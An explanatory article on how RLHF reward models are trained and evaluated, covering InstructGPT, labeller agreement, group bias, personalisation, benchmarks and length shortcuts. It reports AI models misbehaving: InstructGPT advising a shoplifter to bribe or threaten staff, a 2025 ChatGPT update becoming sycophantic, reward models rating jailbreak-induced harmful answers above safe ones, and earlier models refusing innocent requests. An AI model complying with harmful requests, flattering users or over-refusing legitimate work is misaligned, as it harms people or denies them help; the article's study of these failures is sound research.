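Suppose a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and one response gives advice while another declines. Under the training instructions, a labeller should prefer the advice, so the reward model learns to score it higher and PPO makes such answers more likely. Under the evaluation instructions, the same labeller should normally prefer the refusal. Ouyang and colleagues published InstructGPT's answer to this question, which included bribing or threatening an employee. GPT-3 had only continued with a list of other questions, so training the model to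 be more useful made it more dangerous in this case.

The researchers left the conflict in place partly because what a model should refuse depends on the application. For example, a request for offensive text may be legitimate if a developer needs it to train a filter. A model that learns to refuse may also start turning down innocent requests. They left decisions about what to refuse to later work and acknowledged that following harmful instructions was perhaps the models' greatest limitation.

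The mismatch makes the 85% result somewhat more impressive, because the judges were applying a stricter standard than the one behind the reward model. But the two standards lead to different choices only when helpfulness conflicts with truth or safety, which was uncommon in this data. Labellers marked about 7% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive, and most kinds of harmful content were too rare in the models' responses for the team to detect differences from GPT-3. The evaluation instructions also allowed labellers to choose a much more helpful response that was only slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medicine or law. A model could therefore have a high overall win rate and still behave badly in the few cases where the order of priorities matters.

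The training instructions can't fully explain why the rate of invented content rose from 8% after supervised fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning, because labellers followed the same priorities when they wrote the demonstrations for fine-tuning. Separating the causes would have required a second reward model, trained on comparisons that put truthfulness first.

### From InstructGPT to later assistants

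InstructGPT models first became the default in OpenAI's API in January 2022. OpenAI noted that it had trained them on the same human feedback as the models in the study, but by a "slightly different" method. Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* describes one of the API models, davinci-002, as trained by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on model responses that people had rated highly. Its successor, davinci-003, used PPO and a reward model. For a time, then, OpenAI's customers were using models trained with human ratings but without reinforcement learning.

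ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) described its training as the InstructGPT method with changes to the data. People wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant with suggestions from a model, and OpenAI mixed these with the InstructGPT data. To collect rankings for the reward model, OpenAI took conversations between people and the system, picked one of the system's messages at random, sampled several alternatives and had people rank them. OpenAI repeated the cycle of ranking and PPO several times.

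Some of the difficulties from the 2022 study remained. ChatGPT usually guessed what an ambiguous request meant instead of asking. It also wrote convincing falsehoods, and OpenAI explained that reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" to correct them. Demonstrations could make the problem worse, because the best answer depends on what the model has learned, which may be more or less than the person writing the demonstration knows.

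By 2025, OpenAI no longer used a single learned score to define a good response. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a weighted set of reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Developers can adjust the balance between these aims directly, whereas InstructGPT's labellers had to weigh them in every comparison, but developers can also choose the wrong weights. In April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes, and withdrew the updated model within days because it had become too eager to please. The company believes the changes together had weakened its main reward signal.

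OpenAI also returned to the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that the company had traditionally trained ChatGPT's models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This works for openly malicious requests but works badly when the user's intention is unclear. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display and may be planning a celebration or building explosives.

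With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI began training models to be as helpful as possible within the limits of a safety policy. A model trained this way can give a general answer and leave out the dangerous detail. OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning model was safer and substantially more helpful than o3, an earlier model that had learned to refuse, and that GPT-5's remaining failures were less severe. The two models differ in many other ways, but OpenAI saw the same improvements in controlled experiments.

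## How far do people agree, and whose judgment does the score predict?

Many of the labels a reward model learns from would have been different if another person had judged the pair. In the two OpenAI studies, people agreed roughly three times in four, compared with half the time if they had chosen at random.

| Study | Who judged the same pair | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | A labeller and a researcher | 77% ± 2 |
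| Summarisation | Two researchers | 73% ± 4 |
| Summarisation | Two labellers | 72% |
| Instructions | Two labellers who produced training data | 72.6% ± 1.5 |
| Instructions | Two labellers who did not | 77.3% ± 1.3 |

Stiennon and colleagues measured the first two rates on summaries from their smaller supervised model and the third on the full training data, so the small differences between them mean little. The rates do show that labellers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, which had not been true in 2019. In the instruction study, the labellers who produced no training data agreed with each other more often than those who did, even though they came from the same suppliers and had not passed a screening test. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain why.

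Agreement on summaries also depended on which summaries were compared and who compared them. It ranged from about 65% when the least proficient labellers compared two summaries by the same trained policy to about 85% when the most proficient labellers compared a supervised model's summary with the Reddit user's own. Researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed with each other. This suggests that much of the disagreement came from oversights and unsettled conventions, such as how much a missing detail should count, and less from lasting differences in taste.

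### How accurate could a perfect reward model be?

The larger summarisation reward model matched a single labeller's choice on about 70% of pairs. That figure is easier to judge when compared with what a perfect reward model would achieve.

Suppose that a share q of labellers would choose the more popular response in a pair. Two labellers then agree with probability q² + (1−q)², while a reward model that always picks the more popular response matches a single labeller with probability q. An agreement rate of 73% is an average over many pairs, and q can vary between them, so the rate alone does not determine the ceiling. There are two extreme cases:

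- All the disagreement is on toss-ups. Labellers split evenly on 54% of pairs and are unanimous on the other 46%, which gives 46% + 27% = 73% agreement. A perfect reward model gets every clear pair right and half the toss-ups, so it also scores 73%.
- Every pair is equally noisy. Solving q² + (1−q)² = 0.73 gives q = 0.84, so a perfect reward model scores 84%.

Pooling several people's labels helps to distinguish mistakes from close calls, because a majority vote corrects occasional mistakes but cannot settle a close call. Stiennon and colleagues found that, on comparisons with enough shared labels, taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

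This estimate assumes that labellers judge independently and that a researcher chooses as another labeller would. If all the disagreement were on toss-ups, taking the majority of three labellers would have left agreement with a researcher at 72%. If every pair were equally noisy, each labeller would pick the more popular response with probability q = 0.83. The majority of three would pick it with probability 3q² − 2q³, or 0.92, and would agree with a researcher 78% of the time. The observed 77% is much closer to the equal-noise case. Together, the 72% and 77% agreement rates put the ceiling between about 80% and 82%.

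The assumption about researchers looks reasonable, since labellers agreed with them as often as with each other, 72% of the time. Sampling error is a bigger concern. If the true rate after pooling were 75%, the ceiling would be between 76% and 81%. The researchers also excluded comparisons where either person was indifferent. This removed some of the evenly matched pairs, so the ceiling for all pairs is probably a little lower.

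A separate set of figures supports the same conclusion. On pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised model, a labeller agreed with another labeller 68.6% of the time and with a panel of at least three 74.4% of the time. If labellers erred independently and at the same rate on every pair, a labeller would agree with a panel of exactly three 74.4% of the time, and even a perfect predictor would match individual labellers only about 80% of the time. The larger reward model matched them on 70.8% of these pairs, so it predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did, but less well than a panel. Label noise alone therefore does not explain all its errors.

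Both teams nevertheless mostly collected one label per comparison, which covers more comparisons for the same money. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that such data cannot show where labellers disagree, and therefore where a single model is unlikely to suit them all.

### Who were the labellers?

The ceiling calculation treats every minority choice as noise, but it would give the same numbers if one group of labellers consistently wanted something different from the rest.

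Ouyang and colleagues tested how much their reward model depended on who had trained it. They divided the labellers into five groups with about the same amount of data, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers whose comparisons were in the training data and 69.6% for the others. (An appendix reverses the two figures, apparently by mistake.) The drop of about three points suggests that most of the preferences the reward model learned were shared across the team. Labellers outside the team also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the team did.

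These tests provide little evidence about the judgments of people unlike the labellers. All five groups had passed the same screening, in which the researchers looked for applicants who agreed with them on at least about 75% of comparisons. The labellers' shared outlook therefore came partly from how OpenAI selected them. The company could not legally hire by demographic group, so it instead asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for.

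Both teams surveyed their labellers:

| | Summarisation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 21 of about 80 | 19 of about 40 |
| Most common nationalities | American 45%, Filipino 30% | Filipino 22%, Bangladeshi 22%, American 17% |
| Largest ethnic groups | White 43%, Southeast Asian 24% | Southeast Asian 53%, white 32% |
| Women | 62% | 44% |
| Age | 67% under 40, none over 59 | 74% under 35, none over 64 |
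| University degree | 85% | 89% |

The surveys were voluntary, so the labellers who did not reply may differ from those who did. The surveys were also anonymous, so nobody can use them to check whether, for example, American and Filipino labellers preferred different responses.

Ouyang and colleagues point out that the preferences of labellers, researchers and customers all shaped InstructGPT. The researchers wrote the labellers' instructions and ruled on difficult cases, and the customers supplied prompts. Most of these customers had come through a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which favoured people in the company's own networks. A customer's aims can also conflict with its users', for instance if it wants them to spend more time on its platform. The researchers claim only that their method can align a model with a specific group of people for a specific application, not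 that they chose the right group. Stiennon and colleagues considered researchers' own labels a reasonable standard for summaries, but probably not for tasks where people disagree about what a model should do. For those tasks, they recommended hiring labellers from the groups that the model would affect.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured how closely seven openly available reward models matched the opinions of different groups. It used each model to score the possible answers to survey questions, converted the scores into percentages, and compared these with how people in 60 demographic groups answered. The overall match depended mostly on the reward model. On one dataset, the match with all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the order of the groups, from best to worst matched, was similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation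 of 0.67 on questions from American opinion surveys. The models came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, and were further from some religious groups and people with strong political views.

Part of this pattern may come from the method. A reward model that scores all the answers about equally will seem close to any group whose members are evenly divided, and far from a group whose members mostly agree. The results are therefore stronger evidence that reward models fit some groups worse than others than evidence that their scores match the opinions of Southerners.

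### What happens when groups disagree?

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything, such as the labeller's identity, that affects a labeller's choice but is not in the reward model's input. They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, who mostly come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students.

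Suppose that 80% of customers have high incomes and that the two possible responses are worth this much to each group:

| Response | High-income students (80%) | Low-income students (20%) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the grant | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Gives other advice | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Explaining the grant has the higher average value, but 80% of the comparisons favour the other advice. A Bradley–Terry reward model therefore scores the other advice higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. This is the best fit to the comparisons, since no single score could predict more than 80% of these choices. With the KL penalty of the summarisation study (β = 0.05), the ideal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the other advice by 4²⁰, or about a trillion, instead of dividing its responses 80 to 20. Low-income students would therefore almost never hear about the grant.

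More comparisons would not help. If the grant were worth 2 to low-income students instead of 10, the other advice would have the higher average value, but every label would stay the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone cannot, in general, recover average values when there is hidden context. Regression on ratings can recover them if people rate on a common scale, but it gives more weight to people with extreme preferences. That helps in the grant example but could be dangerous in other cases.

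When there are more than two responses, the majority's favourite can score lower than another response. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and equally frequent comparisons of every pair, a reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that each response wins. If 60% of labellers rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then A wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so it gets the highest score even though most labellers prefer A. Without C in the comparisons, A would have come first. The ranking can therefore depend on which other responses the developers sampled.

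The majority could also return A to first place by pretending to like B least, which would cut B's average to 40%. Labellers who know how developers will use their choices may have a reason to misreport their preferences. The risk is probably greater with feedback from the public than from closely supervised contractors.

### Predicting a range of judgments

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose reward models that output a distribution of values for each response instead of one number. In the simplest version, the network gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a labeller prefers a to b is

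$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ indicates that the response's value depends on something the network cannot see. Unlike uncertainty caused by a shortage of data, it does not disappear as comparisons accumulate.

The researchers tested the idea on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They did not tell the network which instruction applied to which comparison. They then calculated r², the share of the variation in value that the text of a response explains. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data but only 0.53 for the two combined, so the method had detected the conflict between the two instructions.

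They also used pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into harmful behaviour. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above the safe one 25% of the time. Another version predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of values. It made the same error 32% of the time when the researchers used the average of its predicted distribution, but only 13% when they used the first percentile, a deliberately pessimistic score. It judged helpfulness with 66% accuracy either way, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

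The disagreement in this experiment came from two sets of instructions, not two groups of people. A pessimistic score is a sensible way to avoid responses that some labellers strongly reject, but it cannot show which response suits the person asking.

### Separate scores for groups

Ouyang and colleagues suggested that developers could train models to represent the preferences of particular groups. Several recent methods do this with reward models. *PAFO* (2026) starts with a reward model trained on everybody's comparisons, which tends to learn the majority's preferences, then trains it further on each minority group's data to produce a specialised version. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) keeps one reward model but adds a constraint during training, so that the model is about equally likely to rank responses correctly for every group. Even with this constraint, one model cannot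 rank two responses correctly for both groups when the groups make opposite choices between them.

Both methods need to know which group each labeller belongs to. A cheaper approach is to describe the group in the prompt and have a language model judge as that group would. Elle found no evidence that such prompts could steer reward models towards a target group's opinions. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared 11 language models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Before tuning, naming a group in the prompt moved the models' judgments closer to that group's real ones for every group tested. Once the models were tuned, this helped only with majority groups and made predictions worse for minority ones. The tuned models tended to predict that any group named in the prompt would find text more offensive. Describing the annotator as a woman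 changed their ratings, for example, although women's actual ratings did not differ from the average.

Ouyang and colleagues note that a model trained for one group can still affect everyone else, so somebody still has to decide whose preferences count. For text that mainly affects a minority, they suggest giving more weight to the preferences of labellers from that minority.

### Separate scores for individuals

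Even within a group, people want different things. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes that person i values a response according to

$$r_i(x,y) = \phi(x,y)\cdot\theta_i$$

where φ is a list of the response's features and θ_i lists how much that person cares about each one. The features are the same for everyone, so the model has to infer only the weights θ_i, which it does from a small number of the person's comparisons.

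GRPO, which trains a policy by comparing each response with others in its group, works less well when the scores reflect different people's tastes. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) instead compares each score with past scores for users with similar preferences, and reports faster training and higher average rewards.

Ordinary reward models adapt poorly to individual preferences. *PersRM-R1* (2025) includes one that chose correctly between 64% and 69% of the time on three test sets, and found that language models that reason before judging did better than models of similar size that do not. Missing information about the user is only part of the difficulty, because reward models also struggle when the prompt makes the user's preference clear. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested 24 reward models on sets of four such prompts, each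 set with four responses in different styles, one suited to each prompt. In a set about armed robbery, one prompt requests a precise legal definition and another an explanation for teenagers at a community workshop. The best reward model picked the right response only 49% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 2,830 questions, each from a different person, with a list of what that person wanted from an answer. Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer to each question that followed the list and one that avoided it. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for general quality, though the answers that followed the list scored somewhat higher. For meeting the person's wishes, those answers averaged about 4.9 out of 5, and the others about 1.5.

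The best accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%, again by Gemini-3-Flash. The models had no information about the person in this part of the test, which makes the result less damning. They could beat chance only where the person's wishes matched what most people like, or where the preferred answer was simply better. When Gemini-3-Flash received the person's list, its accuracy rose to 98–99%. It had also written the answers, which may have made them easier for it to judge.

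A developer is more likely to have a record of someone's past questions than a list of their wishes. Ma and colleagues found that adding this record to the prompt made general-purpose reward models less accurate. Using another model to infer the person's wishes from the record restored their accuracy and often raised it above the original level.

They also trained reward models with five methods, most of them designed for personalisation, starting from language models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. With the larger language model, adding a description of the user improved accuracy in 12 of 15 cases, by up to 7.4 points. But an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, built on the smaller language model without the description, was the most accurate in all three subject areas, at between 69% and 71%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the personalised methods, because several of them normally learn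 from repeated choices by the same person, and this test has only one question from each person.

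## Does a more accurate reward model train a better language model?

Nearly all the accuracy figures so far measure static accuracy, which is how often a reward model picks the better response in a fixed set of comparisons. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report in *RewardBench 2* that their test of static accuracy takes about eight minutes for a reward model with 8 billion parameters. Training a policy and asking people to judge the result takes far longer, so researchers mostly compare reward models by static accuracy.

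### How researchers build the tests

RewardBench, the 2024 test that Wang and colleagues used, was the first such test to be widely adopted. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes its four parts: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The reasoning part, for example, pairs correct programs with buggy ones. Random guessing scores 50%, and the best scores were already above 90% in 2024, which left little room for improvement.

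In many such tests, the better response comes from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model can do well just by recognising the strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to remove this shortcut in *RM-Bench*. For most of their 1,327 prompts, GPT-4o wrote both a good response and a bad one. It produced three versions of each: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In one example, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says it illustrates entanglement. One reward model scored the correct response 4.48, the wrong one 4.47 and a longer wrong one 4.66.

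RM-Bench's "hard" accuracy covers pairs where the wrong response has the more elaborate style. In 2024, the reward model with the best overall average, 70.1%, got only 46.6% of the hard pairs right, which is worse than guessing. By September 2026, a model in the open Skywork-Reward-V2 series had raised the top overall average to 96.0%, according to a table reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (2026).

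Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) from two kinds of data. The first is 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users, and the reward model is correct when it agrees with the vote. The second is 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. The reward model should score the correct responses above the incorrect ones. In the original tests, the best purpose-built reward model agreed with 66.6% of the votes and chose the correct response in 69% of pairs. Agreement with the votes could never have reached 100%, because each vote is one person's opinion.

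RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. In five of its six parts, the reward model scores four responses and is correct only if it scores the single good one highest, so random guessing gives 25%. In one prompt, for example, the user asks for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence, and only one response follows the emoji instruction. A reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly could still fail on up to 30% of the prompts, because it fails if it scores any of the three worse responses above the good one. The sixth part has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and its score also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the gaps among the right ones.

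The highest RewardBench 2 score in a June 2026 comparison was 85.0, which *Skill-RM* (2026) reports for its own generative reward model. Skywork-Reward-V2 scored 84.1. Such averages can hide large weaknesses. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compared several methods on three benchmarks. A Skywork reward model had the best average but scored only 64.1 on precise instructions, compared with 81.9 for the paper's own method.

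### Do the scores predict the results of training?

Frick and colleagues tested this with real users. They took nine reward models that did well on RewardBench. For each of 8,000 prompts, every reward model scored 16 responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used DPO to train nine copies of that language model, one on each reward model's choices, and collected 12,190 votes on Chatbot Arena. The best copy scored 1216 on the site's scale and the original model scored 1178, so the copy would win about 55% of direct comparisons between them. Four of the nine copies did no better than the original. Among these nine reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce language models that did worse with users.

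Accuracy on PPE's own votes was a much better predictor. Its correlation with the users' ratings reached 0.80 when the researchers used each reward model's accuracy on its weaker subjects instead of its average accuracy. That result is less reliable than it looks, because the votes in the test and the votes on the trained models came from the same website. Also, with only nine reward models and dozens of measures, some high correlations would appear by chance.

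Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the performance of policies trained with PPO, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. This comparison used only four reward models, and even the higher figure could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

In a larger experiment, Malik and colleagues used PPO with β = 0.05 to train the same starting policy with 17 different reward models. The policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only. It averaged 54.1 on nine standard tests, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. The researchers also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses from the starting policy. They did this on a different set of seven tests, so the last two columns of the table are not on the same scale.

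| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong ones, same lineage as the policy | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three weak ones, same lineage | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two with the same lineage but different training prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three with a different lineage | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

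The nine strong reward models started from the policy itself or from a later version of it. Their benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained with them differ by at most 1.2. The policy trained with the highest-scoring reward model scored 59.8, slightly below the 60.2 reached with the lowest-scoring one. The best policy of all scored 60.7, and its reward model scored 55.5.

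The benchmark was more informative about bad reward models. Malik and colleagues made these by reversing labels in the training data, and training with the worst one lowered the policy's average score from 54.1 to 38.0.

The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policies trained with them, and a weaker KL penalty did not close the gap with the other policies. These three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with the policy but was trained differently afterwards. RewardBench and RM-Bench also ranked them above the other fourteen, so choosing by either score would have led to the same mistake.

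Yet the same three reward models gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results was 0.87. A benchmark score can therefore be a good guide to how well a reward model chooses among finished responses but a poor guide to how well it works in reinforcement learning.

The experiment's design may have made the nine strong reward models look more alike than they were. The researchers report the best saved version of each policy across a range of training settings, so a policy that later got worse is still scored at its peak. The nine tests also do not measure what people prefer. Lineage may matter less in other settings. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, a reward model from the InternLM2 family produced the third-best Llama policy, though with DPO instead of PPO.

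Other teams have seen the same gap between benchmark scores and training results. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better policy, although the scores tracked reward model quality overall. In *R-Align* (2026), two generative reward models had similar benchmark scores, but one kept improving the policy while the other made its performance collapse.

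### The wrong texts

One reason for the gap is that a benchmark's responses come mostly from other language models, whereas in training the reward model scores only the policy's responses. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the difference. They labelled comparisons with a gold reward model, a fixed model that stands in for human judgment. They then trained five reward models, varying how many of the comparisons were between the policy's own responses. The table shows three of the five, along with two perfectly accurate scorers.

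| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's text | Accuracy on other models' text | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's text | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Trained only on other models' text | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Gold reward model | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |
| Gold ranking with smaller gaps | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

A benchmark made of other models' text would rank the first three reward models in the wrong order for this policy. The one that scores highest on such a benchmark, at 76.2%, is only 9 points better than guessing on the text it would have to score in training.

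### Errors near the top

Accuracy also counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, although some mistakes do far more damage than others. Suppose a policy can write 100 responses to a prompt, and a reward model ranks them perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. Only 99 of the 4,950 pairs are in the wrong order, so its accuracy is 98%. But best-of-N will return the worst response whenever it is among the candidates, and reinforcement learning will push the policy towards it. A second reward model, whose only mistake is to reverse the middle 20 responses, gets 190 pairs wrong. Its accuracy is lower, at 96%, but it still ranks the best response first.

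Mistakes in the middle are not always harmless, however. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which the push on each response equals

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where π(y) is the response's current probability and r̄ is the policy's average score. Suppose an excellent response has a score of 1 and a probability of 0.001, a mediocre one has a score of 0.8 and a probability of 0.1, and everything else scores −1. The average is about −0.82, so the push is 0.0018 for the excellent response and 0.16 for the mediocre one, or 89 times as much. The policy fills up with mediocre answers and can stay there for a very long time.

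A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 would speed up learning here. A reward model that gives a bad but common response a middling score can stall training, even if it never ranks that response above the best one. Errors usually have little effect on training when they involve responses that the policy almost never generates or that score below the policy's average.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design a new accuracy measure. It does not count a wrong ranking as an error if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again with a gold reward model in place of people. The new measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them was always below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

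### Scores that are too close together

A reward model can also rank every response correctly and still be nearly useless for reinforcement learning. Suppose the policy writes a good and a poor answer to a question equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both are 100% accurate and give an average score of 0.5. But the good answer beats that average by 0.5 under the first model and by only 0.01 under the second, so the training signal favouring it is 50 times weaker under the second. Putting both models' scores on a common scale may not help, because the second may use most of its range to separate sensible answers from gibberish that the policy never writes.

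Razin and colleagues measure this separation by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over responses that the policy itself produces. It is 0.25 for the first reward model in the example and 0.0001 for the second. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

A variance 2,500 times smaller therefore makes the minimum time about 14 times longer. The result holds for both the gold score and the learned score, however accurate the reward model is.

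Their experiment supports this. The scorer that kept the gold ranking but had smaller gaps between scores improved the policy more slowly than the less accurate reward models did. Even the gold reward model did worse than a learned one for the first couple of passes through the prompts. After one pass, the policy's gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' text. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial scorer with small gaps, and Razin and colleagues do not claim that accuracy is harmful in general. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

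High variance does not help if the scores are wrong. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own score the most, but the model was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gain in gold score. The best reward model also differed between policies, because the same reward model can separate one policy's responses well and another's hardly at all. This might help explain the poor results with mismatched lineages, although the RewardBench 2 experiment did not test it.

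Best-of-N doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best possible one for it. This is probably part of why benchmark scores predict best-of-N results so much better.

### Forecasting the gain from repeated ratings

In October 2026, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, proposed a way to estimate directly how much people would gain. A developer takes a few hundred responses, has at least two people rate each one, and scores them all with the reward model. The method then predicts how the average human rating would change if high-scoring responses became more common. Each response gets a weight proportional to e^{tr}, where r is its score. This has the same form as the ideal policy in RLHF, with t in place of 1/β. For a small KL divergence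 d from the original mix, the gain is approximately

$$\Delta(d) \approx A\sqrt{d} + B\,d, \qquad A = \sqrt{2}\,\frac{\text{Cov}(J,r)}{\sigma_r}$$

where J is the human rating and σ_r is the standard deviation of the scores. A measures how closely ratings and scores move together. B corrects for what happens as weight moves towards the highest scores, and a negative B means that the gain is starting to level off. For example, if ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with the scores, A is 0.71. At d = 0.1, the first term predicts a gain of 0.22 points. If B is −0.4, the forecast drops to 0.18.

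Choi and colleagues tested the method on existing ratings of summaries, translations and stories. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gain on the rest. At d = 0.1, the average error was between 4% and 17% of the average gain. On the summaries, leaving out B raised the error from 0.017 to 0.031. A forecast based only on how consistent the ratings were had an error of 0.088, so agreement between raters is a poor guide to whether a proxy is worth optimising. Standard curve-fitting methods did about as well as the formula when they had the same data, which suggests that the repeated ratings matter more than the equation.

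The researchers checked the forecast only for very gentle optimisation, up to d = 0.1, whereas even best-of-2 normally reaches 0.19. The forecast also assumes a fixed collection of responses, but a policy in training writes new ones. In their one test with a trained policy, they trained it with DPO and used a second reward model in place of human raters. The gain was 0.021, about half of what the same divergence would have produced under ideal reweighting. The forecast was off by 0.017 on average, only a little better than predicting no gain. Nobody has yet tested the method on a training run whose outputs were judged by people.

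### What to measure before training

A developer who only wants to pick the best of several responses can reasonably start from a benchmark that covers the right subjects. For reinforcement learning, a benchmark is mainly useful for ruling out poor reward models. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the top scorer's training recipe rather than just downloading the model. The developer would apply the recipe within their own setup, starting from a model with the same lineage as the policy and using similar prompts.

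The most useful measurements come from the policy's own text. The developer can draw several responses to each of a sample of training prompts and have people compare them, with extra attention to the responses that the reward model scores highest. The comparisons give the reward model's accuracy on this text, and Frick and colleagues' results suggest looking at the weakest subject as well as the average. The data also show how far apart the reward model's scores are for each prompt. If the developer wants something more specific than general quality, a test for it may be worth building. Ma and colleagues report that scores on their personalised benchmark matched the results of best-of-N and PPO more closely than scores on other benchmarks did.

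Rating 300 responses a second time lets the developer forecast the early gains, but a short training run is a more direct test. People can compare responses from several saved versions of the policy with those of the starting model, and the developer can check whether their preference for the policy's responses rises with the reward model's score. The developer needs to recheck the accuracy and spread of the scores during training, because both depend on what the policy currently writes.

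## What does the score reward that people did not intend?

A reward model can favour a response that people would not want for two reasons. It may have learned a shortcut, such as scoring long or confident responses highly because the preferred responses in its training data tended to be long or confident. Or the labels may be wrong, because a response fooled or flattered the labellers. Better-chosen comparisons can correct a shortcut, but not a mistake that the labellers keep making.

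Both causes can contribute to the same bias, as they probably did when the 2020 reward model exaggerated its labellers' taste for longer summaries.

### Length, doubt, position and style

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available reward models for shortcuts. Four of them, three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one from the Allen Institute for AI, score near the top of RewardBench 2. The fifth is an older model built on the DeBERTa network.

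The researchers tested for length bias using school mathematics problems. For each problem, a language model produced a correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether or not it is padded. The older model did no better than chance on the unpadded solutions, but it usually chose the correct one when it was padded. Several of the newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was padded, even though padding doesn't make a solution less correct. Developers had chosen these models' training data to remove the preference for long responses, and the experiment suggests that they overcorrected.

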